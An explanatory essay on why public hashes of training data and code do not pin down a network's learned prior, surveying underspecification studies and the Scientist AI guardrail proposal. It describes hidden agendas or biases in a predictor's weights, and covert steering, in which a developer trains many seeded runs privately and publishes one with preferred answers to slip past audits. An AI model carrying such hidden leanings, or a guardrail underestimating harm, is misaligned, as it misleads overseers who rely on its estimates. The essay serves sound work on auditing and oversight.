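# Why committing to training data and code does not pin down a neural network's learned prior

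## What a public training commitment covers and what it is expected to guarantee

A training commitment is a public, dated and unalterable statement of what a developer will use to train a neural network. It is usually a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the files holding the training data and code. The developer publishes the hash before training starts and the files afterwards, so anyone can check that the files have not changed. The commitment is meant to let outsiders rule out hidden influence on the network's answers, because if the developer fixed in advance everything that shapes the network, nobody could have manipulated it later.

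That reasoning holds only as far as the committed data and code determine the network's behaviour. They mostly determine its answers to questions like those in the training data, but on other questions, two runs of the same code on the same data can produce networks that answer differently.

The gap matters most where people have to take a network's output on trust. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such system, the Scientist AI, which answers questions with probabilities and pursues no goals of its own. One intended use is as a guardrail. When another AI system proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. If the estimates were too low for even a few harmful actions, the software would let those actions through.

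### How training works

A neural network is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes a question encoded as numbers and computes an answer, often a probability. The predictor is the trained network viewed only as a function from questions to answers.

Training starts from random weights. They come from a pseudo-random generator, a program that expands one starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking numbers. The code then groups the training examples into batches and works through them in some sequence, the data order, which usually comes from the same generator. For each batch it computes the loss, a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones. It also computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves all the weights a small step the opposite way:

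new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the loss on this batch

A large run repeats this step many thousands of times. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so a small early difference can persist or grow.

Developers then test the trained network on held-out data, examples from the same source that they kept out of training. A good score shows that the network has done more than memorize its training examples. It is weak evidence of how the network behaves on off-distribution inputs, those unlike both the training and the held-out data.

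The training recipe consists of the architecture (the layout of the function), the loss, the rule for taking steps, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the code.

### What a hash fixes

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, so a developer who publishes a dataset's hash in March cannot produce an altered dataset in June that matches it.

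The hash also conceals the file, so a developer can commit to data while keeping them private for now. Short secrets, however, can be guessed. If the developer commits to a seed below four billion, a reader can hash every possible seed and look for the match. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random string to the seed before hashing and later reveals both. For a dataset of many files, the developer hashes each file and then hashes the list of hashes, so that one short string covers the whole dataset.

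A valid hash proves that a file existed in its present form by a certain date. Someone other than the developer must confirm the date, because the developer could change a date on its own web page. The hash is not evidence that the training run used the file or that the file's contents are sound. The developer could also have published several other hashes under other names and revealed only the convenient one.

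### Three things called a prior

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities someone assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data. In discussions of neural networks, the word has at least three meanings, and a training commitment applies to each very differently.

The **explicit prior** is a probability distribution over hypotheses that the designers write down. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an undated post that appears to be from early 2024, gave a formula for it. A hypothesis H whose shortest description in some chosen language takes L bits gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L), so every extra bit halves it. The 2025 paper keeps this form. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the data D:

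P(H | D) is proportional to P(H) × P(D | H)

The second factor, the likelihood, measures how well H explains the data. The result is the Bayesian posterior. The ideal system answers a question by averaging the predictions of all hypotheses, each weighted by its posterior probability.

The **distribution of initial weights** is the rule the code uses to draw the network's random starting weights. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a formal treatment of the same design, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give this distribution its own symbol and distinguish it from the Bayesian prior. They note that a developer can initialize the network so that its raw scores start near zero, which corresponds to probabilities near one half, far from the very low harm estimates that would be dangerous.

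The **learned prior** is a trained network's leanings on questions its training data do not settle. Suppose a network learns to tell cows from camels, and every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand. "Judge by the shape" and "judge by the background" fit those photographs equally well, but they disagree about a cow on sand. If the shape rule takes 20 bits to describe and the background rule takes 22, the explicit prior favours the shape rule by four to one. If no other rules are considered, the posterior gives "cow" a probability of 0.8. An ordinary trained network might give 0.99 or 0.03, depending on which rule it learned, with the same training loss either way.

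Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Bengio and colleagues (2025) point out that, under the usual objectives, a model scores as well by putting all its belief in one explanation as by spreading it over several. Their objective is meant to reward spreading belief over several.

Only the explicit prior is written down as a distribution over hypotheses, because it is the only one the designers choose directly. The code includes the rule for initial weights, but that rule gives probabilities for weights, and converting those into probabilities for answers would mean working through an astronomical number of weight settings. The learned prior results from the whole training run, so it cannot be written down before training ends, and afterwards people can examine it only piecemeal, by putting questions to the network. A developer who says that "the prior is public" has normally published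 the explicit prior or the initialisation code, not the learned prior that users will encounter.

### One correct answer, at a point training does not reach

The strongest theoretical reason to expect much from a commitment is a uniqueness claim. Bengio and colleagues (2025) consider it critical that the Scientist AI have only one valid probability for each query, because if several answers were equally correct, a hidden process inside the system could choose among them without penalty and use the choice to influence the world.

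Their argument for uniqueness is that an explicit prior and a dataset determine one posterior, which gives one probability for each question. The exception is a question whose premise has probability zero. A conditional probability is a ratio, and in this case it is zero over zero, so any number satisfies the training objective. They would exclude such questions. For all others, the training objective reaches its global optimum exactly when the network outputs the posterior probability. The 2026 paper formally requires the objective to equal zero at the posterior and be positive for every other predictor.

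If training reached the optimum, the developer would need to commit only to the dataset and the explicit prior. Seeds, data order and hardware could vary, because every successful run would end at the same function.

The 2025 paper concedes that no real training run reaches the ideal, because computing power is always finite, and that this leaves room for unexpected behaviour. It compares the search for good theories to a search for mountains by someone who can barely see and has only an altimeter. The searcher can't be sure of having found every peak without visiting every spot on the map. Bengio and colleagues (2026) add that any one network with finite training may be overconfident on some rare queries, because their accuracy guarantee concerns the bulk of queries and improves only as training continues. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues,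 describes a random network at the start and a disinterested ideal at the end, and places the difficulty in the training between them.

A small average loss still allows large errors on some questions. Suppose the loss is the average squared difference between the network's probability and the correct one, and training ends with a loss of 0.001. The network could then answer 249 out of 250 questions exactly and be off by 0.5 on the last. The 2026 paper limits such errors by requiring that safety-relevant questions carry at least a fixed share of the weight in training. With a share of one per cent, the same loss still permits errors of about 0.3 on every safety question if all other answers are exact. The requirement keeps errors on safety questions small only when the total loss is well below the share.

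For such residual errors, the 2025 paper proposes confidence intervals around the network's estimates, and stricter thresholds where the intervals are wide. This should work for errors that further sampling can reveal, but it works less well when the network has missed a plausible hypothesis. Bengio explained in the earlier post that sampling from the network does not expose such a gap, because the network gives the missing hypothesis almost no probability and so hardly ever produces it. He suggested searching beyond the network's own samples and feeding in existing human theories.

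A commitment to data and an explicit prior therefore fixes the target of training. But a great many predictors lie close to that target, and which one the developer gets depends on something outside the commitment.

### Does a short-description prior keep out hidden agendas?

Bengio and colleagues (2025) have a second argument that would make a commitment more reassuring. If a theory of the world explains the data and also encodes a hidden goal, it needs extra bits to describe the goal. Ten extra bits reduce the prior probability by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would need many more than ten. They expect the likelihood to be lower too, because instructions that serve a goal would tend to make the theory's predictions of real data less accurate. They add that this threat needs more research.

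This argument has some force when applied to the exact posterior. But the penalty applies only once, while evidence accumulates. A theory that is ten bits longer makes up the difference if it fits each of 10,000 records better by a thousandth of a bit. This could happen if the data contain traces of a real strategic actor. The 2026 paper replies that a posterior that models a malicious agent is not itself a malicious agent, and that it would assign high probability to the harm such an agent causes, which makes the guardrail more cautious. The penalty also depends on the language in which the designers measure length, and the 2025 paper leaves that choice open.

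The factor of 1,024 applies to descriptions of theories and does not carry over to a network that is merely trained towards the posterior. A network has a fixed number of weights, each stored in a fixed number of bits, so a training run that leaves a hidden tendency in the weights produces a file of the same length as one that does not. Networks may well be biased towards simple functions anyway, but that bias is part of the learned prior, and nothing guarantees that it matches simplicity as measured in the designers' chosen language.

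The 2025 paper also describes a weaker pressure that does carry over. A network of limited size that uses capacity for long-term plotting has less left for accurate prediction, so its loss should rise on some inputs. This pressure plausibly works against elaborate schemes, but it gives little protection against a simple bias that requires no planning, such as slightly low harm estimates for one kind of product.

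Bengio and colleagues (2026) in effect accept the distinction. They treat a malicious process hidden in the weights as a deviation of the network from the posterior. The prior over theories does not control this deviation, and they address it with a separate bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They also set aside the possibility that someone engineers the explicit prior or the dataset.

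### Levels of commitment

Developers can commit to more or less. The levels below run from the loosest to the strictest, and each presupposes the ones above it.

| Level | What the developer fixes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Data and recipe in words | A description of the sources, the architecture and the method | Every detail the description omits: filters, file versions, default settings |
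| Exact code and hyperparameters | Hashes of the dataset, the scripts, the settings and the software libraries | All random choices |
| Seed | The number that starts the pseudo-random generator | Who chose that number, and any ordering that depends on the machines |
| Data order | The full list of which example goes into which batch, and when | Rounding and timing in the hardware |
| Arithmetic | The chips, their number, and the order in which they add numbers | Whether anybody carried out this run |
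| Proof that the run took place | Evidence that these inputs produced these weights | Choices made before the commitment |

Seed and data order have separate rows because the seed does not always determine the order. In a run spread over many machines, the order can also depend on the number of machines and on where the run resumes after a crash. Arithmetic has its own row because computers round. In standard double precision, adding 1 to 10^16 and then subtracting 10^16 gives 0, but subtracting 10^16 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different weights from the same code and seed. Such differences between runs are called nondeterminism.

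The 2026 paper models training as a probability distribution over possible runs, with randomness from initialisation, batch sampling and noise in the training steps. Committing to the exact code fixes this distribution, and also committing to the seed, data order and arithmetic singles out one run from it.

Several projects now publish far more than the finished weights. On its project page, *Apertus*, the Swiss AI Initiative describes its model's data, code, weights and methods as documented and reproducible. Marin, an open development lab with non-profit funding, released a newer model, Snowball, trained on ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Feuer (2026) announced it on 29 October 2026 in *Post-Training in the Open*. Under Marin's own evaluation policy, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best models of similar size with downloadable weights.

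Feuer states that all the information needed to reproduce Snowball is public on the code-sharing site GitHub and the chat service Discord, with a full technical report due in November. If so, the release reaches the level of exact code and hyperparameters. Whether it also specifies the seed, data order and arithmetic depends on what "reproduce" means. Recreating the same weights requires all three, but machine-learning researchers often use the word for training a model of similar quality, which requires none of them. An auditor would have to check the repositories for each item, and would still need separate evidence that the published materials produced the published weights.

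The announcement also came with a finished model, whereas a commitment has to come before the result. GitHub almost provides a commitment automatically, because its software stores a hash and a date with every change to the code. However, a repository's owner can rewrite that history, and Discord users can edit their messages. For the hashes to serve as a commitment, an outside party would need to have recorded them at the time.

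A developer can also release all of its training data without making the origins of that data fully open. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the American research institute's November 2025 announcement of a model family, promises the entire "model flow" and full traceability back to the training data. argmin's *Open and Shut*, a blog post on what "open" should mean, praises Olmo's model report for detailing all the data, but notes that the team generated some of the mathematics text with Qwen and used reasoning traces from GPT-4, two models whose own training data are closed. A hash fixes that text as firmly as any other, and outsiders can retrain on it, but they cannot examine the data used to train the models that wrote it.

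### Covert steering and honest accident

Covert steering means getting a desired behaviour from a network through choices that a commitment leaves open, without visibly breaking the commitment. For example, a developer who has committed to data and code but not to a seed could train many networks in private, compare their answers on a few questions of interest, and publish the one whose answers it prefers. The hashes of the data and code would still match. The company as a whole need not be involved, since an engineer who can restart jobs may have enough access to do this.

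A developer who trains once with an arbitrary seed can, by accident, get the same network as one who trains many times and picks a run for its bias on certain questions. The first developer didn't intend the bias and may not have noticed it. Because the published weights are identical, examining them alone can't distinguish the two cases. The cases differ in how many runs there were and what the developer knew when choosing one.

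If a leaning turns up by chance in one run out of 1,024, a developer who trains once has about a 0.1 per cent chance of getting it. One who trains 1,024 times and looks for it has about a 63 per cent chance of finding it. Picking one of 1,024 runs is ten bits of choice. Bengio and colleagues (2025) also count ten bits against a hidden agenda in a theory, though the two figures measure different things. A thousand runs of a small network are cheap, but a thousand runs of the largest are beyond anyone's budget.

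Bengio and colleagues (2026) forbid one version of this practice in their design. Their training process may not rank or select predictors, including intermediate versions saved during a run, by the consequences of deploying their answers. An auditor can check the committed code for a selection rule of this kind. But a person can also make the same selection by hand, by comparing finished networks and deleting all but one, and that choice does not appear in the code.

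## Measuring what the data and recipe leave undecided

How much a developer can gain by choosing among finished networks from a committed recipe depends on how differently those networks behave. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found that runs of the same recipe usually give different answers. They call a recipe underspecified when it can return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data. Such predictors can behave very differently on off-distribution inputs.

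Held-out scores cannot measure this, because held-out examples come from the same source as the training data. If that source contains no cows on sand, a network can give any answer about them without affecting its score, however many held-out examples there are. D'Amour and colleagues point out that a training process that selects predictors only by these scores returns an arbitrary one of those that score equally well, even when one of them would behave as intended.

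Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) proposed a measure of underspecification in *Predicting is not Understanding*. They consider the largest group of predictors that all have low loss on training and held-out data, but any two of which disagree on nearly every off-distribution question. The degree of underspecification is the size of that group as a share of all the predictors the architecture can express. Taken literally, this definition fails for the yes-or-no questions they apply it to. If networks A and B disagree on nearly every question, and B and C do too, then A and C must agree on most questions, so no group can have more than two members. This problem doesn't affect their practical conclusion that held-out scores can't be used to choose a predictor for off-distribution use without a further assumption, such as that shape matters and background does not.

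### An example with two weights

Suppose a model computes w1·x1 + w2·x2. In every training example, the two inputs are equal and the right answer is 2·x1. When both inputs equal x, the model outputs (w1 + w2)·x, so it is right whenever w1 + w2 = 2. This equation has two unknowns, so infinitely many pairs of weights solve it, including (1, 1), (4, −2) and (2, 0).

Which solution gradient descent finds depends on where it starts. The squared error on one example is (w1 + w2 − 2)²·x², and its gradient is the same for both weights:

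2·(w1 + w2 − 2)·x²

Each step therefore changes w1 and w2 by the same amount. The sum moves towards 2, while the difference w1 − w2 never changes. Training that starts at (0, 0) keeps a difference of 0 and ends at (1, 1). Training that starts at (3, −3) keeps a difference of 6 and ends at (4, −2).

Both trained models have zero error on the training data and on any held-out example with equal inputs. However, the training data determined only the sum of the weights, so their difference depends on the starting point. On the input (1, −1), the model outputs that difference, w1 − w2, which is 0 for one model and 6 for the other. If the rule behind the data is 2·x1, the correct output is 2, so both models are wrong.

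D'Amour and colleagues show the same effect in a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 equally well, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30 per cent with the first pair and below 5 per cent with the second. In their simulations, the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure, and some equally good fits predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

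### Why weight decay does not solve the problem in deep networks

Developers often add weight decay, a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, to the loss. In the two-weight model, this removes the ambiguity. If x² averages 1 and the penalty is 0.01·(w1² + w2²), the loss has a single minimum, at w1 = w2 ≈ 0.995. Training converges there from either starting point, so both models output 0 on (1, −1). That output is still wrong if the true rule is 2·x1, but it no longer depends on the starting point.

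Even here the effect is slow. With a learning rate of 0.1, the sum of the weights settles within about 20 steps, and after that the prediction error hardly changes, but the difference between the weights shrinks by only 0.2 per cent per step. If training stopped after 500 steps, the model started at (3, −3) would still output about 2.2.

The ambiguity returns if the model has one more layer and computes a1·b1·x1 + a2·b2·x2, with the same penalty on all four numbers. The products a1·b1 and a2·b2 take the place of w1 and w2. The smallest penalty for a positive product w is 0.01·2w, reached by setting both factors to √w. The total penalty then depends only on w1 + w2, as long as neither is negative. The pairs (1.99, 0) and (0, 1.99), and every pair on the line between them, therefore have the same loss. Their answers on (1, −1) range from 1.99 to −1.99, so weight decay rules out the answer 6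 but does not determine a single answer. Gradient descent ends at an answer of about 1.6 if it starts with a1 = b1 = 0.3 and a2 = b2 = 0.1, and at about −1.6 if the two starting values are swapped.

Real networks have many layers and far more ways to reach the same loss. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, compared deep networks with a linear model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When he repeatedly trained the linear model with regularisation, its accuracy had a standard deviation below 0.01 percentage points, because every run approaches the same optimum. His deep networks were also regularised, with weight decay, but different runs did not approach a common solution. About 36 per cent of 60,000 runs classified one particular test image correctly.

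### The stress-test procedure

A stress test exposes differences of this kind by putting off-distribution questions to several networks from the same recipe. D'Amour and colleagues used essentially the same procedure for all their deep networks, and an auditor with enough computing power can apply it to a committed recipe:

1. Train the recipe several times, changing only the seed.
2. Confirm that the held-out scores are nearly equal.
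3. Give every network the same off-distribution tests, chosen for the intended use.
4. Compare the spread of the results with the spread of the held-out scores.

An auditor can score subgroups separately, such as patients with different skin types, or change all the inputs systematically, for instance by using photographs from a different camera. The auditor can also alter one detail of a single input and record whether the answer changes. For a guardrail, this could mean submitting the same proposed action twice with only the manufacturer's name changed.

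A wide spread in stress-test scores can have other explanations. Some networks may be better overall, in which case their held-out scores would predict their stress-test scores, so D'Amour and colleagues compute the rank correlation between the two. The test set may also be so small that the spread is due to chance, so they compare the observed variation with what they would expect if the errors fell at random among the networks.

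The number of runs limits what an auditor can find. If one run in twenty shows some behaviour, ten runs will miss it about 60 per cent of the time, and a hundred runs less than 1 per cent. More runs do not help if the tests do not cover the behaviour. Varying the seed also explores only some of the available predictors. Teney and colleagues note that different initial weights do not always produce very different networks, so they train several networks together and add a penalty that pushes each to rely on different features of the input. When they applied this to answering questions about photographs, they got three networks that agreed on most training and held-out questions but relied on different parts of the picture.

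### Image, language and medical networks

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also fine-tuned a much larger classifier, Big Transfer (BiT), 30 times, each time starting from the same trained weights and training further on a narrower task. They pre-trained BERT, a Google language model from 2018, from scratch five times on general text and fine-tuned each result 20 times per task.

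| Network and task | Runs | Held-out result | Off-distribution result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, photographs | 50 | Accuracy 75.9%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated photographs: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| BiT, photographs | 30 | Accuracy 86.2%, standard deviation 0.1 points | Photographs with altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| BERT, similarity of sentences | 100 | Correlation with human ratings 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation 0.3 to 0.7 |
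| BERT, what a pronoun refers to | 100 | Accuracy 96.0% to 96.5% | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation 0.26 to 0.51 |

On pixelated photographs, scores varied more than twenty times as widely between ResNet-50 runs as they did on ordinary photographs. Scores on ordinary and damaged images showed no clear correlation, so the network that did best on ordinary images was not reliably the best on damaged ones. The BiT figures may slightly overstate how much committing to a recipe leaves undecided, because the 30 BiT runs used three different rules for drawing initial weights, and committing to the exact code would fix that rule.

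The results were less extreme on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The standard deviation was about twice that on ordinary ImageNet photographs for ResNet-50, and five times for BiT. For BiT, the ImageNet score also partly predicted the ObjectNet score, with a rank correlation of 0.47. Average accuracy hides much of the disagreement between runs. Two ResNet-50 runs gave different labels to 16 per cent of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51 per cent of ObjectNet photographs.

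The language tests measured how much networks relied on a shortcut, the association between gender and occupation. In the sentence-similarity task, a network rates how similar "a doctor is walking" is to the same sentence about a woman and to the same sentence about a man. Comparing the gap between the two ratings across many occupations with the actual share of women in each job shows how closely the network follows those shares. Some runs followed them closely and others much less so, with little relation to accuracy on the task. Fine-tuned networks that came from the same pre-training run resembled one another, especially in the pronoun task, so the pre-training seed had an effect that fine-tuning did not remove.

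The medical evidence is weaker. Ten networks that detect eye disease from retinal photographs varied more in performance on a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample from that camera did not explain the difference. Among ten networks that classify skin conditions, accuracy varied more for some skin types than overall. The variation looked systematic for one of these skin types (p = 0.03) but was consistent with chance for another. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

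Fifteen further networks predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records, with held-out scores between 34.6 and 36.6 on a scale of 100. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis, the scores fell and spread out. The fifteen included three architectures, so the seed does not explain all of the spread. But two networks that differed only in their seed also responded very differently, and most of the decisions that flipped in one did not flip in the other.

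Preprocessing choices can have the same effect as a seed. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 versions of a linear model that computes genetic risk scores for eye pressure, each with a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic markers. All did about equally well on British participants, but their results on other participants varied far more, and the rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. A developer who committed to a description of the method but not the exact list of markers could still choose any of the 1,000.

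### One hundred versions of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found the most striking spread in an earlier experiment, reported in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the network has to decide whether one sentence implies the other. All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the data order and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

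On held-out MNLI pairs, accuracy ranged from 83.6 to 84.8 per cent, and any two networks agreed on 93 per cent of the labels on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test set built to catch networks that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, with a mean of 19 and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Some networks used the shortcut on every such pair, while others used it on only some of them.

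Even off-distribution, the 100 networks behaved reasonably consistently in five of the six main categories of HANS. When the first sentence was in the passive ("the student was stopped by the doctor"), every run failed, with accuracies between 0 and 4 per cent. In this case the data and recipe determined the answer, but the answer was wrong. An outsider could discover that failure by rerunning the recipe once, but would need many runs to see how widely the subject-object results vary.

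McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many equally attractive local minima, and that small differences at the start determine which one the network reaches. A later result by Juneja and colleagues, described in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports this. They examined the same 100 networks and found that those using the shortcut and those using grammar lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of weight settings from which training runs downhill to the same low area. Weight decay and longer training cannot be relied on to merge such basins.

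McCoy's group expected that repeating the pre-training as well would produce more variation. The 100 BERT networks of D'Amour and colleagues partly support this, since results on HANS and most of the other stress tests for this task differed systematically between the five pre-training runs.

### Newer language models and the effect of scale

BERT is small and old, and developers now mostly build models that generate text one token at a time. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) studied seeds in such models by extending Pythia, an open family of language models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. All 50 runs used the same code, settings and text. The seed determined the initial weights and how the text was split and grouped into batches.

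Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was largely stable across seeds. The individual answers were not. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means two networks always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. κ between seeds stayed at about 0.5 from early in training until the end. If two networks would agree on a quarter of the questions by chance, a κ of 0.5 means they agree on about 62 per cent. Some of the disagreement arises because small models guess on questions they cannot answer, and on several of the harder tests models of every size did no better than chance.

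The measured gender bias also varied a lot between seeds. van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to unreliable tests, with too few or poorly built questions, rather than to real differences between the networks. The BERT results could have the same problem. But fine-tuned networks from the same pre-training run resembled one another, which they would have no reason to do if the BERT variation were only random error in the test.

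It is still unclear whether the spread between runs shrinks as models grow, and the available comparisons conflict. BiT is much larger than ResNet-50 and had seen far more data, and its runs disagreed on only 25 per cent of ObjectNet photographs, compared with 51 per cent for ResNet-50. But disagreement on ordinary photographs fell proportionally more, from 16 to 6 per cent, so a greater share of the remaining disagreement was off-distribution. When image contrast was altered, BiT's accuracy varied more than twice as much between runs as ResNet-50's. The BiT runs also shared their pre-trained weights, which probably made them more alike.

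Larger language models have sometimes been less stable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases, and estimated that true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Other researchers have traced much of this instability to training settings that developers can improve, so size itself may not be the cause. In PolyPythias, only two of the 50 runs were clear outliers. Both were at the largest model size and had sudden spikes in the loss, which a developer would notice without a stress test.

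D'Amour and colleagues give a theoretical reason to doubt that size alone solves the problem. They analysed a simplified network whose first layer has random weights that training never changes, and let the number of neurons and training examples grow without limit. In that limit, two networks with independently drawn first layers have indistinguishable held-out error, yet some small shift of the inputs roughly triples the error of one and barely affects the other. The analysis covers only this simplified network.

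The models in these experiments are tiny by 2026 standards. Repeating the largest training runs dozens of times would cost too much, so evidence about the largest models has to come from smaller ones or repeated fine-tuning. Van der Wal and colleagues found that several measures of how training proceeds followed very similar paths at all five model sizes, so small models are a reasonable guide to the general course of training. But this result is not evidence that small models predict how much answers will vary from seed to seed in a far larger model.

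### How much the architecture decides

Some researchers believe that the architecture mostly determines what a network learns. If they are right, a published architecture and dataset might narrow the possible predictors more than the BERT results suggest. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) argued for this view in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, using a large sampling experiment. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the batch-by-batch training method described earlier.

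They compared two ways to obtain a network that fits the training data: ordinary training from random initial weights, and repeatedly drawing random weights without training, keeping only the draws that classify every training example correctly. Nobody could draw weights this way for a network of useful size, so they estimated the result with Gaussian processes, an approximation that becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. They then trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks per experiment and counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set appeared.

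The two methods favoured largely the same patterns. Random drawing alone made some patterns hundreds of orders of magnitude more probable than others, and the favoured ones were simple and mostly correct. Several variants of gradient descent gave similar results. Mingard and colleagues conclude that a network's leanings come mainly from the way its architecture turns weights into functions, and that the optimiser and settings such as batch size make a smaller but measurable difference.

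This is good news for anyone who judges a commitment, because it suggests that a developer gains little by switching from one common optimiser to another. But separate runs can still give different predictors. The experiment estimates how probable each pattern of answers is, and each run draws one pattern from that distribution. The random-drawing method is a form of Bayesian sampling, with the initial weights serving as the prior, so its samples vary wherever the data do not determine the answer.

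These experiments are also limited because they count two networks as the same function if they give the same labels on the training and test examples. By that definition, the two-weight models at (1, 1) and (4, −2) are the same function, since they agree whenever x1 = x2. The 100 BERT networks, which agree on most MNLI pairs but give different answers about doctors and lawyers, would look much more alike than they are. Most of the experiments also used small datasets, such as handwritten digits and film reviews, with only two possible labels. The finding may well hold for off-distribution questions too, but sampling on ordinary test data cannot establish that.

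### Equal accuracy, different answers

Jordan argues that differences between runs are mostly harmless. He trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with identical settings and different seeds. Their test accuracy averaged 94.4 per cent, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points. To find out whether the best runs were really better, he split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on one half were on average only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than the rest on the other half. He estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 points, so a developer who searched for the best seed would gain almost nothing in accuracy.

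Across training runs, a network's errors on different test images are almost independent. One image was classified correctly in 36.2 per cent of runs and another in 60.7 per cent. If the errors were independent, both would be correct in 22.0 per cent of runs, and the actual figure was 21.8. Over thousands of images, these chance differences cancel out in the overall score. For yes-or-no tasks, Jordan showed that the variance of the test score between runs is roughly the error rate divided by twice the number of test questions. With 1,000 questions and an error rate of 20 per cent, the standard deviation is one percentage point, so a spread of that size on ordinary test data should not surprise an auditor.

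"Harmless" here refers to average accuracy. A person who asks one question gets one network's answer, which for some questions depends on the seed. Independence also makes the odds of deliberate selection easier to calculate. If a developer cares about ten yes-or-no questions, and each splits the runs evenly and independently, about one run in 1,024 will give all ten preferred answers, with hardly any effect on overall accuracy.

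Jordan reports that the argument weakens off-distribution, even for averages. He trained 1,000 smaller image classifiers on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on several kinds of images. The standard deviation was 0.034 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same objects, more than seven times as large. Among 50 runs, the highest and lowest accuracies on sketches would differ by over a percentage point on average. Accuracy also varied much more on the other sets of unusual images than on ordinary photographs. He calls the cause unknown and treats distribution shift as an exception to his main finding.

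For a training commitment, the exception covers the cases people worry about most, because a guardrail has to judge proposed actions that may resemble nothing in its training data. Jordan's result is reassuring about how often the guardrail will be right on familiar cases, but much less so on unfamiliar ones.

### What a committed recipe fixes

Committing to the data and the exact code therefore fixes a distribution over predictors, and the released network is one draw from it. A network trained with the BERT recipe will almost certainly fail on passive sentences, but its score on sentences with subject and object swapped depends on the draw.

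A developer can choose a recipe that narrows the distribution. Jordan compared two changes to his CIFAR-10 training that lowered average accuracy to the same 87.5 per cent. Removing data augmentation, the random flips and shifts that vary each image during training, gave 3.5 times as much variance between runs as removing 80 per cent of the images. Two recipes with the same average accuracy can therefore leave different amounts undecided. In a preliminary result on the kidney data, D'Amour and colleagues found that a network trained without time-of-day information did as well on held-out records as the original. At least in that case, the developer could rule out an unwanted dependence without losing accuracy. McCoy and colleagues suggest using training data that cover more kinds of sentence, and architectures with stronger built-in biases. Each of these measures narrows the distribution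 only on questions that somebody has noticed are open. Training many networks and averaging their answers reduces the dependence on any one run, but the average can still be wrong.

Outsiders who rerun a committed recipe with their own seed learn about the distribution of networks it can produce, but not how the released network answers the questions the recipe leaves open. Their run could score 19 per cent on the exchanged sentences while the released network scores 60, even if neither side did anything wrong. They would also have to run the stress tests on the released weights.

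## Fixing the initial weights and the random seed

If a developer publishes the seed along with the data and code, outsiders can repeat the released run, apart from hardware differences. But they cannot tell from the seed how the developer chose it. A settings file containing the seed 3407 looks the same whether that was the first seed the developer tried or the one they kept after rejecting thousands of others.

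Even if a developer must commit to the seed before the official training run, they can still choose it for the model it produces. They can train with different seeds in private, pick one, and only then publish a commitment that contains it. The official run then repeats a run whose outcome they already know.

Trying several seeds is common and often innocent. In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) recommends tuning the seed like any other hyperparameter, because the pre-trained language models of the time were quite sensitive to it. He also examined 85 publications from the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, and found that more than half used seeds in ways he considers risky, such as relying on one fixed seed for replicability. A developer may have trained many networks simply to tune the seed for accuracy, so an auditor can't treat the search itself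 as a sign of steering.

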